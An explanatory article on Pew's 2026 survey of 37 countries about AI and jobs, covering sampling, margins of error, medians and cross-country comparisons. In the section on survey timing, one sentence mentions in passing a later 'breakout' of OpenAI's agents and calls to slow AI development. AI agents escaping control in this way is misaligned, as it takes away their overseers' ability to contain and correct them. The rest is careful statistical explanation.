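# Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries on AI and jobs: what it found and how to read it

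## What Pew asked, whom it asked and when

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 37 countries on attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI). Far more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years than to increase it. The share expecting fewer jobs was 76% in Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States, and much lower in most middle-income countries.

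Pew is a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington that studies public opinion and social trends and takes no position on policy. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Laura Silver, Richard Wike, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert wrote its report on the 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, published in autumn 2026. The report also covers inequality, awareness of AI and regulation, and follows an October 2025 Pew report on 25 countries.

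### The question

Pew publishes the wording of its questions and the overall percentages in a document called a topline. In the U.S. topline, the jobs question begins "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years" and asks, "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to..." (Pew Research Center, 2026). Respondents could choose more jobs, fewer jobs, "will not make much difference" or "not sure". Some saw "more jobs" first and others saw "fewer jobs" first, so that neither answer benefited from always being at the top of the list. In the other countries, Pew asked about jobs in the respondent's own country.

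The percentage of adults who chose "fewer jobs" is the fewer-jobs share, and the percentage who chose "not sure" is the not-sure share.

The question is about jobs in the country as a whole. A nurse who feels safe in her own post can answer "fewer jobs" because she is thinking of call centres, and someone who expects to lose his job to a machine can answer "more jobs" because he thinks the wider economy will make up for it. The American figure of 71% therefore does not mean that 71% of Americans fear for their own work.

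Pew also did not ask how many jobs would be gained or lost, so a person who expects AI to remove 1% of jobs gives the same answer as one who expects it to remove half. The question does not cover pay, hours or unemployment. It concerns only the effect of AI, so a respondent can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs while something else, such as the care of an ageing population, adds them. It also covers the 20 years to 2046, so an answer of "fewer jobs" fits someone who expects losses next year as well as someone who expects them in the 2040s.

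The American survey listed "not sure" as an answer, and Pew counted it separately from skipped questions. People generally choose "not sure" more readily when it is offered than they volunteer it. In a telephone or face-to-face interview, the share giving that answer can depend a good deal on whether the interviewer reads the option out. A difference in the not-sure share between the United States and another country may partly reflect how the option was presented.

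The order of questions can also affect the answers. In the American topline, the jobs question comes after one on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Someone who has just answered "more concerned" may be slightly more likely to expect job losses. This would affect the overall share of Americans who expect job losses more than the differences between groups of Americans, because they all answered the same questionnaire.

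### The countries

Outside the United States, Pew put the question in its Global Attitudes Survey, a yearly international poll, in the spring of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for an August report on India names 36 places besides the United States, which together make up the 37. (A June report from the same survey, by Wike, Silver, Fagan and colleagues (2026), *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, has "36-country survey" in its subtitle. The subject there was foreign opinion of the United States, so the Americans presumably stand outside the count.)

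Pew groups the countries as high-income or middle-income. It uses the World Bank's classes, which are based on national income per person, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the June report. The table arranges the 37 countries by region and by the World Bank classes in force that spring.

| Region | High-income | Middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | |
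| Latin America | Chile | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru |
| Europe | France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | |
| Middle East and Turkey | Israel | Turkey, West Bank and East Jerusalem |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Philippines, Sri Lanka, Thailand |
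| Sub-Saharan Africa | | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa |

The survey covered 18 high-income and 19 middle-income countries, a count that includes the West Bank and East Jerusalem. More than half of the high-income countries are in Europe.

The survey did not cover China, Russia, Ethiopia, Egypt, Vietnam or Iran. It did cover most of the other very large countries, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, but China alone has about a sixth of the world's people and is one of the two leading producers of AI. The survey also included no country that the World Bank classes as low-income, so its "middle-income" results don't cover the poorest countries.

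### How Pew reached people outside the United States

Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre directed the interviews for Pew, using a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online methods. The aim in each country was a sample that represents the adult population. Pollsters get such a sample through random selection, in which chance decides whom they approach. Random selection distinguishes this kind of survey from an online poll that anyone can join, and it allows pollsters to calculate a margin of error.

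A random sample never matches the country exactly, because some people are harder to reach than others and some refuse to take part. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the responses. If people under 30 make up 20% of a country's adults but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent counts double and each older one counts for slightly less than one. Weighting works well when the young people who answered think like those who did not, but it cannot correct for differences between the two groups.

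Translation may also affect the answers, because a phrase such as "will not make much difference" may sound more definite in one language than in another. The interview method varies too, and some people are more guarded, or more agreeable, with an interviewer in front of them than alone at a screen. These differences could explain a gap of a few points between two countries, but probably not a gap of 30 or 40.

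### The American panel

The American answers come from the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys repeatedly. Pew has recruited members by post since 2018. It draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult in each household with the next birthday. Most members answer online, and a small number speak to an interviewer by telephone. Interviews are in English or Spanish.

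The jobs question was in Wave 195, a round of questions that ran from 22 to 28 June 2026 and had 3,488 respondents. This wave probably supplied the American figures in the 37-country report. The share expecting fewer jobs is 71% in the wave, the same as the American figure in the report. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) for an earlier release from the wave is also labelled "Global AI" and mentions questions that Pew was keeping for future reports.

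Pew's published account of its methods covers an earlier wave of the same panel, from March 2026. In that wave, Pew first gave each member a weight that reflected their chance of having been recruited. It then adjusted the weights until the sample matched the adult population on age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, frequency of internet use and voting in the 2024 election. Finally, it trimmed the most extreme weights so that no single respondent counted for too much.

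In the March wave, 87% of the panel members Pew approached took part. To recruit the panel, Pew had first approached people with a survey, which 12% answered. Of those then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active when the wave started. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%.

A 3% response rate would distort the jobs figure only if the people who stay in the panel viewed AI differently from people of the same age, education, party and so on who never joined or who dropped out. People who fill in online surveys for small payments may well be more comfortable with computers than other people, which is presumably why Pew includes internet use in its weighting. Some difference could remain after weighting.

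### How many people, and when

Pew and its local partners interviewed more than 42,000 people in 37 countries between early February and mid-May, according to Horváth (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444.

Horváth's dates don't include the American wave in late June, so the 42,000 are probably the respondents outside the United States. That would average about 1,170 in each of the 36 places, consistent with the figure of around 1,000 adults in most countries in Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026). With the 3,488 Americans, the total is roughly 46,000. Another release from the spring survey had a similar sample size, which Baptist News Global's *Worldwide both Israel and Netanyahu are not liked* gives as 44,657 people in three dozen countries, including the United States.

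The interviews, including those in the United States, ran from early February to 28 June. The American wave began about a month after the interviews in other countries ended.

Pew interviewed people over several weeks in each country. It had only just started in a few countries, and was preparing to start in the rest, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. It began in Pakistan on 8 April, and it waited until after Ramadan in nearly all the Muslim-majority places. Most people therefore answered during or after the first weeks of a war that was pushing up energy prices.

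In around a third of the countries, Pew Research Center found that people who answered later viewed the national economy significantly more negatively than people who answered earlier. One of these countries was South Korea, which has one of the two highest shares of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs. It is unclear whether the war also made people more pessimistic about AI and jobs, because Pew ran this analysis only on views of the economy and of the United States. Answers about the next 20 years should be less sensitive to a month of high energy prices than answers about the economy today, though respondents do not always separate the two.

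The interviews abroad also ended before the summer events that put AI higher in the news, above all the breakout of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). Horváth points out that respondents could not have known about the breakout. Euronews' *Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs* (2026) appeared in September amid calls to slow AI development, which came later still, after the American wave of the survey had also ended.

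### Terms for reading the percentages

A **percentage point** is the unit of difference between two percentages. The fewer-jobs share in the United States rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. That is an increase of 7 percentage points, or 11 percent, because 7 is 11% of 64. News reports sometimes confuse the two.

A **plurality** is the largest single group of answers, whether or not it exceeds half. In Hungary, according to Horváth, 50% expected fewer jobs, 17% not much change and 6% more jobs, while over a quarter were unsure. On these rounded figures, "fewer jobs" was a plurality but just short of a majority.

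The **median** is the middle value when the national percentages are put in order, which with 37 countries is the 19th. Every country counts equally, so Singapore, with about six million people, has the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A median of 50% therefore does not mean that half of all the people in the 37 countries gave that answer.

The medians for the different answers to a question also may not add up to 100%. Pew Research Center (2025) reported medians of 34% who had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% who had heard a little and 14% who had heard nothing, for a total of 95%. Part of the gap is people who gave no answer, but even without them the sum need not be 100%, because the middle country for one answer is usually not the middle country for another.

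The **margin of error** is the range around a survey percentage within which the true figure would fall in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share who gave the answer, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If 50% of 1,000 people sampled in a country expect fewer jobs, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025. The square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. The margin shrinks as the share moves away from 50%, so for 76% in the same sample it is ±2.6 points. It also shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many people.

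Actual margins of error are somewhat wider than the formula gives. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which reduces precision. Face-to-face interviewers often visit several homes in one neighbourhood, where people tend to resemble each other, and this reduces it further. For the 3,488 Americans, the simple formula gives ±1.7 points, but Pew states ±1.8, about the margin for a simple random sample of 3,000.

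The margin of error for the difference between two countries is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so two countries at ±3.1 points each have a margin of about ±4.4 points on the gap between them, before any adjustment for survey design. Groups within a country have wider margins than the country as a whole. In the American wave of March 2026, the margin was ±1.9 points for all 3,507 respondents and ±2.8 points for the 1,504 who were Republican or leaned Republican. In a country with 1,000 respondents, a group that makes up a fifth of the sample has a margin of about ±7 points.

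These margins of error cover only the role of chance in who ends up in the sample. Pew warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of surveys can add further error, and there is no formula for calculating it.

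## Reading the results country by country

Respondents chose from four answers, and a country's fewer-jobs share is easier to judge next to the other three. The table ranks ten of the 37 countries by that share. The seven highest figures come from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the survey by the Russian news agency АПН. The full American answers come from Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, the Hungarian ones from Horváth, and the medians from TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure.

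| Country | Fewer jobs | Not much difference | More jobs | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 76% | – | – | – |
| United States | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Greece | 68% | – | – | – |
| Canada | 61% | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 61% | – | – | – |
| France | 60% | – | – | – |
| Hungary | 50% | 17% | 6% | over 25% |
| Japan | 49% | – | – | – |
| Nigeria | 26% | – | 27% | – |
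| **37-country median** | 46% | 13% | 9% | 25% |

The shares for the missing answers must add up to what is left of 100%. In Australia and South Korea, only 24% of adults gave an answer other than "fewer jobs", so neither "more jobs" nor "not sure" can be above 24%. In Nigeria, "fewer" and "more" together add up to 53%. The remaining 47% thought AI would not make much difference, were not sure or gave no answer.

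### What a median of 46% means

The four medians add up to 93%. People who gave no answer account for some of the missing 7 points. Rounding can account for at most 2, since each figure is off by no more than half a point. The rest is missing because the middle country differs from one answer to the next. Three invented countries show how large this effect can be.

| Country | Fewer jobs | Not much difference | More jobs | Not sure | Total |
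|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| B | 45% | 25% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 15% | 45% | 100% |
| **Median** | 45% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 85% |

The medians across A, B and C add up to only 85%, even though everyone gave an answer and nothing was rounded. With other figures, they could add up to more than 100%. The four medians in Pew's survey are therefore not the answers of a typical country. Subtracting 9% from 46% also doesn't show that "fewer" typically leads "more" by 37 points. Finding the median lead would require calculating the lead in each of the 37 countries and taking the median of those.

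The 46% is the median of the national figures, so in the middle country, less than half of adults expect fewer jobs. It isn't a share of the world's people, because every country counts equally regardless of population. For example, 26% of adults in Nigeria and 50% in Hungary expect fewer jobs, and the average of those two figures is 38%. But Nigeria has roughly 15 times as many adults as Hungary, so only about 28% of the two countries' combined adults expect fewer jobs.

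The median does support conclusions about countries, however. If the 19th of 37 figures is 46%, then at least 19 countries have a fewer-jobs share of 46% or less. So in most of the countries surveyed, fewer than half of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. By the same reasoning, there are at least 19 countries where a quarter or more of adults were not sure, and at least 19 where no more than 9% expected more jobs.

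### Three claims about "fewer jobs"

A statement such as "most countries expect AI to cut jobs" can mean at least three things:

| Claim about a country | Countries where it holds |
|---|---|
| More people expect fewer jobs than expect more jobs | 36 of 37 |
| "Fewer jobs" is the most common of the four answers | 34 of 37 |
| A majority of adults expect fewer jobs | between 7 and 17 of 37 |

The invented countries above show that some of the three claims can be true while others are false. In country A, all three are true. In country B, "fewer jobs" is the most common answer, at 45%, but not a majority. In country C, twice as many people expect fewer jobs as expect more (30% against 15%), but the most common answer by a wide margin is "not sure".

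Nigeria is the only country where "fewer" does not beat "more", which gives the count of 36. Thailand and the Philippines resemble country C. According to TechSpot, more people there chose "not sure" than "fewer jobs". Taking out these two and Nigeria leaves 34 countries where "fewer jobs" is the most common answer. (TechSpot also has the number 34, but attaches it to the comparison of "fewer" with "more".)

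The figures above show that between 7 and 17 of the 37 countries have majorities. Seven countries, from Australia down to France, have shares of 60% or higher. The median country, the 19th, is at 46%, so at most 18 countries can be above 46%. Japan is one of them, but at 49% it does not have a majority, which leaves at most 17. Those 17 include Hungary, whose 50% is rounded and could be slightly above or below half. If it is not above half, the maximum is 16.

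Even the top of that range is less than half of the 37 countries. A journalist can correctly write that "fewer" was a more common answer than "more" in almost every country, but not that a majority in almost every country expects job losses.

Sampling error also affects these counts, particularly the last. In a sample of 1,000, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 3 points, so a result of 51% or 52% is only weak evidence of a majority among the country's adults. The seven countries at 60% or above are far enough from 50% to avoid this problem, but Hungary's result is compatible with anything from about 47% to 53% of its adults.

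### Nigeria's gap of one point

In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer. Whether that one-point gap means anything depends on its margin of error, which has a different formula from the one for comparing two countries. Two countries have separate samples, and chance affects each on its own. In Nigeria, both percentages come from the same sample. Each person could choose only one answer, so a sample that happens to have too many people who expect more jobs will tend to have too few who expect fewer. The gap therefore varies more by chance than a gap between two separate samples.

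Write *p*₁ for the share who say "more", *p*₂ for the share who say "fewer" and *n* for the sample size. The variance of a share, which measures how much it jumps about from sample to sample, is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances plus an extra term, 2*p*₁*p*₂/*n*, for the tendency of the two answers to move in opposite directions. Adding these up and simplifying gives:

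margin of the gap = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

The sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ is 0.53 and the squared difference is 0.0001. With *n* = 1,000, about the usual sample size in the survey, the expression under the root is 0.5299/1,000, or about 0.00053. Its square root is 0.023, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.045, so the 1-point gap has a margin of error of ±4.5 points. With 1,170 respondents, the average outside the United States, the margin would be ±4.2 points.

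The Nigerian sample is compatible with a lead of more than 5 points for "more jobs" and with a lead of more than 3 for "fewer". If exactly as many Nigerians expected more jobs as expected fewer, about two samples in three would still show a gap of a point or more in one direction or the other. Pew would have needed to interview over 20,000 Nigerians for a 1-point gap to exceed its margin of error. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because the unrounded gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 2 points.

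Nigerians are evenly divided between expecting more jobs and expecting fewer. Nigeria can still be listed as the one exception among the 37 countries in the published figures, but this doesn't mean that Nigerians on balance expect AI to create jobs. Optimism is unusually common there, with 27% expecting more jobs, three times the median of 9%. The share expecting fewer jobs is 20 points below its median. Both differences are several times the margin of error, so chance can't explain them.

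### Whether the United States is third

The American share of 71% is the third highest, behind 76% in Australia and South Korea and ahead of 68% in Greece. The American margin is ±1.8 points. For Greece, a sample of 1,000 and a share of 68% give ±2.9 points. The margin on the gap between these two separate samples is:

√(1.8² + 2.9²) = √11.65 ≈ 3.4 points

The 3-point gap is slightly smaller than that. If the true shares in the two countries were equal, a gap of 3 points or more would turn up about one time in twelve. So the figures suggest that the United States is ahead of Greece but don't establish it. The calculation also leaves out weighting in the Greek sample, which would widen the margin. Nor does it account for differences in how the two surveys presented the "not sure" option, which could move either share by more than chance would.

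The United States' position is clearer relative to its other neighbours in the ranking. Its gap with Australia or South Korea is 5 points, with a margin of error of about ±3.2. Canada and the United Kingdom are 10 points below the United States and 7 below Greece. The United States is therefore third or fourth, so "among the highest" is a safer phrase than "third".

The same arithmetic applies to the rest of the table. Two countries with 1,000 respondents each need to be at least 4 points apart, and preferably more, before their order means much. The table is therefore more useful read in bands: Australia and South Korea in the mid-70s, the United States and Greece around 70%, Canada, the United Kingdom and France around 60%, Hungary and Japan around half, and Nigeria around a quarter. The gaps between bands are real, but the order within a band could easily change if Pew ran the survey again.

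### Leaving out "not sure"

People who are not sure have not rejected the idea that AI will reduce jobs, and some analysts prefer to leave them out and look only at those who gave a definite answer. The calculation divides the fewer-jobs share by the total of the three definite answers:

- United States: 71 / (71 + 10 + 5) = 71 / 86, or about 83%
- Hungary: 50 / (50 + 17 + 6) = 50 / 73, or about 68%

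Both shares go up, but Hungary's goes up more because more Hungarians were not sure. The gap between the two countries falls from 21 points to 14, so about a third of the difference comes from how many people gave a definite answer, and the rest comes from what those people expect.

This calculation is fair for showing which way people lean among those who have a view. It also helps when comparing Pew's results with a poll that did not offer "not sure", or when checking whether a difference between two countries only reflects how readily people say they don't know. Anyone who uses it should state the base, as in "83% of Americans who gave a definite answer" rather than "83% of Americans".

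Leaving out people who were unsure is misleading when readers take the new figure for a share of the whole population. Hungary goes from an even split to what looks like a two-thirds majority, although no one's answer has changed. The effect is greater in the invented country C, where 30% expected fewer jobs and 45% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure gives 30/55, or about 55%. A journalist could then report that a majority expects job losses in a country where the most common response was to make no prediction. The same could happen with Thailand or the Philippines.

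Taking 68% as an estimate of what Hungarians would say once everyone had made up their minds also assumes that the people who are unsure would eventually divide in the same way as the others, which they may not. TechSpot reports that in many of the middle-income countries, people with lower incomes and less education are more often uncertain. Leaving out the unsure therefore leaves out a disproportionate number of poorer people, whose views may differ.

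A more cautious approach is to work out the extremes. The share of Americans who expect fewer jobs would stay at 71% if none of the unsure came to that view and rise to 85% if all of them did, a large majority either way. In Hungary the range is from 50% to about 77%, so almost any movement among the unsure towards "fewer jobs" would produce a majority, but we can't tell how large it would be.

Dropping people also makes the sample smaller, which widens the margin of error. If country C had 1,000 respondents, its 30% would have a margin of ±2.8 points. The recalculated 55% would be based on 550 people and have a margin of ±4.2 points.

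The recalculation does not work on medians. Dividing 46 by the sum of 46, 13 and 9 gives 68%, but this combines figures from different countries, so it does not describe the typical country. With the invented countries, the same shortcut gives 45/65, or 69%. Recalculating within each country first gives 82% for A, 56% for B and 55% for C, with a median of 56%.

The ratio of "fewer" to "more" answers stays the same whether or not the unsure are included. It is about 14 to 1 in the United States, about 8 to 1 in Hungary and roughly 1 to 1 in Nigeria. The ratio is best for showing direction, but it becomes unstable when the "more jobs" share is very small. In the United States, raising that share from 5% to 6% would lower the ratio from 14 to 12.

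### Countries where many people are not sure

The median not-sure share is 25%. The fewer-jobs share needs the most care in countries where the not-sure share is above 35%, because more than a third of adults there made no prediction. Thailand and the Philippines are the most likely to be above 35%, since "not sure" was the most common answer in both. But with four answers available, "not sure" could be the most common with less than that, for example with 32% if "fewer jobs" had 30%. Pew's topline for the survey gives the exact percentages.

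The share of adults who were not sure cannot be above 35% in several countries. It is 14% in the United States. "Fewer jobs" and the other known answers limit it to 24% in Australia and South Korea, 27% in Hungary and 32% in Greece. In Canada, the United Kingdom and France, it could pass 35% only if 5% of adults or fewer gave all the remaining answers. That is hardly plausible, because the median for "not much difference" alone is 13%. The fewer-jobs shares in Japan and Nigeria leave more room, so a high not-sure share is possible in both.

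Hearing little about AI seems to be only part of the reason people are not sure. Hungarians and Americans are about equally familiar with the subject (49% and 48% have heard or read a lot about AI, according to АПН), yet the not-sure share is nearly twice as high in Hungary. Some of this difference may come from the way interviewers presented the option. Some of it may also reflect considered answers, as a person can follow the news about AI closely and still think that nobody can know what it will do to a country's jobs by 2046.

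## Comparing richer and middle-income countries

Of the 37 countries, 18 are high-income, including all seven where 60% or more of adults expect fewer jobs. If income were unrelated to the answers, the chance of all seven being high-income would be about 1 in 320 (18/37 × 17/36 × 16/35 × … × 12/31). *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the expectation is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones.

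The national figures also put the median fewer-jobs share among the 19 middle-income countries at 46% or lower. At most 18 of the 37 countries can be above the overall median of 46%. At least nine of those are among the 18 high-income countries, since the top seven plus Hungary and Japan are all at 49% or more. That leaves at most nine middle-income countries above 46%, which is fewer than half. The middle-income median could be much lower, as Nigeria is at 26%.

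The two groups are broad. When Pew did the survey, the World Bank classed countries as high-income if their national income per person was above about $13,900 a year, and as middle-income if it was between about $1,100 and that threshold. Pew's middle-income group includes both Pakistan, at around $1,500, and Malaysia, which at over $11,000 is much closer to the high-income threshold than to Pakistan.

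### Differences among rich countries

Among the high-income countries, income is much less closely linked to the share of people who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Japan and South Korea have almost the same national income per person, roughly $36,000, but the share is 49% in Japan and 76% in South Korea. Greece has less than half of Canada's income per person at market exchange rates, but its share is 7 points higher. Singapore, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany are all richer than France, but their shares are all below France's 60%.

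A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relationship. Among the nine high-income countries with known shares, the rank correlation between income and the fewer-jobs share is about 0.46. With only nine countries, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in five.

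Language may matter as well. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares nine countries, eight of which are also in Pew's survey. In Pew's results, shares range from 61% to 76% in the four English-speaking countries (Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom) and are 60% or lower in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The one-point gap between the United Kingdom and France could easily be chance. English-language news and social media might spread the same worries across the English-speaking countries, but a common language can't explain the results in South Korea or Greece.

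### Awareness of AI

Moira Fagan, who co-wrote the Pew report, offered Euronews an explanation. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), she said that people in wealthier countries are more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI, and that greater awareness goes with a stronger belief that AI will eliminate jobs.

In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that awareness of AI correlated strongly with a country's income. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Tangermann reports the same figures in *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Lippert and colleagues report that awareness has grown since then, so the 2025 figures are only a rough guide to 2026.

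The second half is harder to test. Awareness doesn't account for the differences among rich countries. Hungarians and Americans are about equally likely to have heard a lot about AI, but the shares who expect it to lead to fewer jobs differ by 21 points. Awareness was also about equal in Japan and France in 2025, and the shares expecting fewer jobs there differ by 11 points.

Awareness could still explain part of the gap between rich and middle-income countries. Suppose 50% of adults in a rich country have heard a lot about AI, compared with 13% in a middle-income country, and that in both countries these people are 20 points more likely than everyone else to expect fewer jobs. The 37-point difference in awareness would then add about 7 points (0.37 × 20) to the gap between the countries. For awareness alone to produce a 20-point gap, people who have heard a lot would have to be 54 points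 more likely than everyone else to expect fewer jobs. Few differences between groups in opinion surveys are close to that size.

This calculation leaves out indirect effects. Someone who has read little about AI may pick up a gloomy view from better-informed relatives or colleagues, who are more common in Germany than in Kenya. The calculation also groups people who have heard a little about AI with those who have heard nothing. People who have heard nothing are presumably the most likely to answer "not sure", so having many of them could by itself give a country a low share of people who expect fewer jobs.

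### Why countries can mislead about people

"Greater awareness goes with a stronger belief" could mean that in countries where people have heard more about AI, a larger share expect it to lead to fewer jobs. It could also mean that within a country, the people who have heard more about AI are more likely to expect job losses. The first can be true even if the second is false, so inferring the second from the first is an error, called the ecological fallacy.

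Here is an example with two invented countries of 100 adults each:

| | Country D (richer) | Country E (poorer) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about AI | 50 people | 10 people | 60 people |
| ...of whom expect fewer jobs | 30 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 32 (53%) |
| Have heard less | 50 people | 90 people | 140 people |
| ...of whom expect fewer jobs | 35 (70%) | 27 (30%) | 62 (44%) |
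| **Fewer-jobs share, all adults** | **65%** | **29%** | **47%** |

In Country D, awareness is higher and the share of people expecting fewer jobs is 36 points higher. But within each country, people who have heard a lot are 10 points less likely to expect fewer jobs, so something other than awareness must be raising the share in D, such as a recent wave of layoffs. Pooling everyone into one sample reverses the pattern within countries: people who have heard a lot look 9 points more likely to expect fewer jobs, because most of them live in D.

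To avoid the mistake, an analyst has to compare people within each country first, then check whether the result is similar across countries. The same applies to income, because the finding that people in richer countries expect more job losses does not show that richer people within a country do.

Attitudes vary enough within countries for such an analysis. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in 29 countries put the same questions to the public. The questions covered worry about AI taking over jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was among people living in the same country.

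Gaps between countries can be large even when country accounts for only 5% to 7% of the variation. If half the countries are at 60% "yes" on a yes-or-no question and the other half are at 40%, the variance of all the answers (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each country's share is 0.1 away from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is 0.1², or 0.01. That is 4% of the total, although the two groups are 20 points apart. For a question like this, 5% to 7% corresponds to a gap of about 22 to 26 points. Most of the variation is within countries because even in a country at 60%, four people in ten give the other answer.

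### The kind of work people do

People in rich countries might expect more job losses because more of them have office jobs, and today's AI is better at writing, analysis and programming than at planting rice or laying bricks.

Economists measure this as exposure to AI, an estimate of how far AI could do or aid the tasks in a job. In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed, compared with 40% in emerging market economies and 26% in low-income countries. In May 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an index that covers only generative AI. The ILO estimated that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations with some exposure, compared with 11% in low-income countries and 25% worldwide.

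Both sets of estimates point in the same direction as Pew's results, but their widest contrasts involve low-income countries, which Pew didn't survey. The closest comparison is the IMF's 60% for advanced economies against 40% for emerging markets. It is inexact because the IMF counts Hungary, Poland and Chile as emerging markets, while Pew counts them as high-income. Both sets of estimates are also older than the survey, and exposure grows as AI becomes able to do more tasks.

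Exposure is also different from job loss. A surgeon who uses AI to read scans has an exposed job but may keep it and do it better. The IMF tried to separate exposed jobs where AI is likely to help the worker from those where it is more likely to replace some of the work. Jobs at risk of replacement made up about 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 24% in emerging markets, a gap of 9 points, compared with 20 for all exposed jobs. If people's expectations followed the risk of replacement, they might differ only fairly modestly between rich and middle-income countries.

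Some polling suggests that people in rich countries do have office work in mind. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a survey of 15 countries by the polling firm Public First, in which people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI. They were especially worried about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level jobs.

But the income pattern reverses when people are asked about their own jobs. The Gallup International Association, a network of polling firms, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that 36% overall were worried that AI could replace their jobs and 46% were not. The worried share minus the unworried share was +7 points in low-income countries, 0 in middle-income countries and −20 in high-income countries.

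People in rich countries were not more worried about their own jobs, which suggests that they didn't expect job losses mainly because they saw their own work as exposed. They may be thinking of other people's jobs, or counting on finding new work or receiving unemployment benefits. In a poorer country, someone with little saved and no benefits has more reason to worry about even a small risk.

The reversal could also be partly due to who answered. The Express Tribune reports that in Pakistan, 52% of respondents were not doing paid work and nearly 26% gave no answer. Only about 23% said whether they were worried, with 13% worried and 10% not. A net figure based on less than a quarter of the sample is weak evidence about the country as a whole, and similarly few people may have answered in other poor countries.

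### People who are not sure

The share of people who say AI will lead to fewer jobs could also be low in middle-income countries simply because more people there are unsure. One way to test this is to leave out those who are unsure, as in the earlier comparison of the United States and Hungary.

Among the middle-income countries, Nigeria gives the clearest test of how much uncertainty can explain the gap with the United States. In Nigeria, 26% of adults expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. If everyone else was unsure or gave no answer, 49% of those with a view (26 out of 53) expected fewer jobs. That is the highest possible figure, because anyone who answered "will not make much difference" would lower it. The American figure is 83%. The gap between the two countries is 45 points among all adults and at least 34 points among those who gave a view, so uncertainty explains at most a quarter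 of it. If few Nigerians were unsure, leaving out the unsure would widen the gap.

By the same calculation, a country where 40% expect fewer jobs would match the American share of 83% among those with a view only if about 52% of its adults were unsure. For a country at 30%, about 64% would have to be unsure. The median not-sure share across the 37 countries is 25%, so uncertainty alone is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the United States and countries at these levels.

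The "not sure" answers probably matter most in Thailand and the Philippines, where they were the most common response. Yet Bautista and colleagues report that in the International Social Survey Programme data, the Philippines showed the highest concern about AI of the 29 countries on all three questions, including the one about jobs. A person can worry that AI will take over many jobs and still be unsure whether the country will have fewer jobs in total 20 years from now.

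### Economic optimism and the age of the population

People in fast-growing countries may expect more jobs with or without AI. Pew has often asked whether today's children will be better or worse off financially than their parents, and people in rich countries have tended to be gloomier than people in many middle-income ones. Someone who expects the economy to keep growing might see AI as one more source of growth.

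General attitudes to AI partly fit this explanation. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* reports that richer countries were consistently more pessimistic when Pew asked people in 2025 whether AI made them more concerned or excited. But the least sceptical countries included two richer ones, South Korea and Israel, as well as India and Nigeria.

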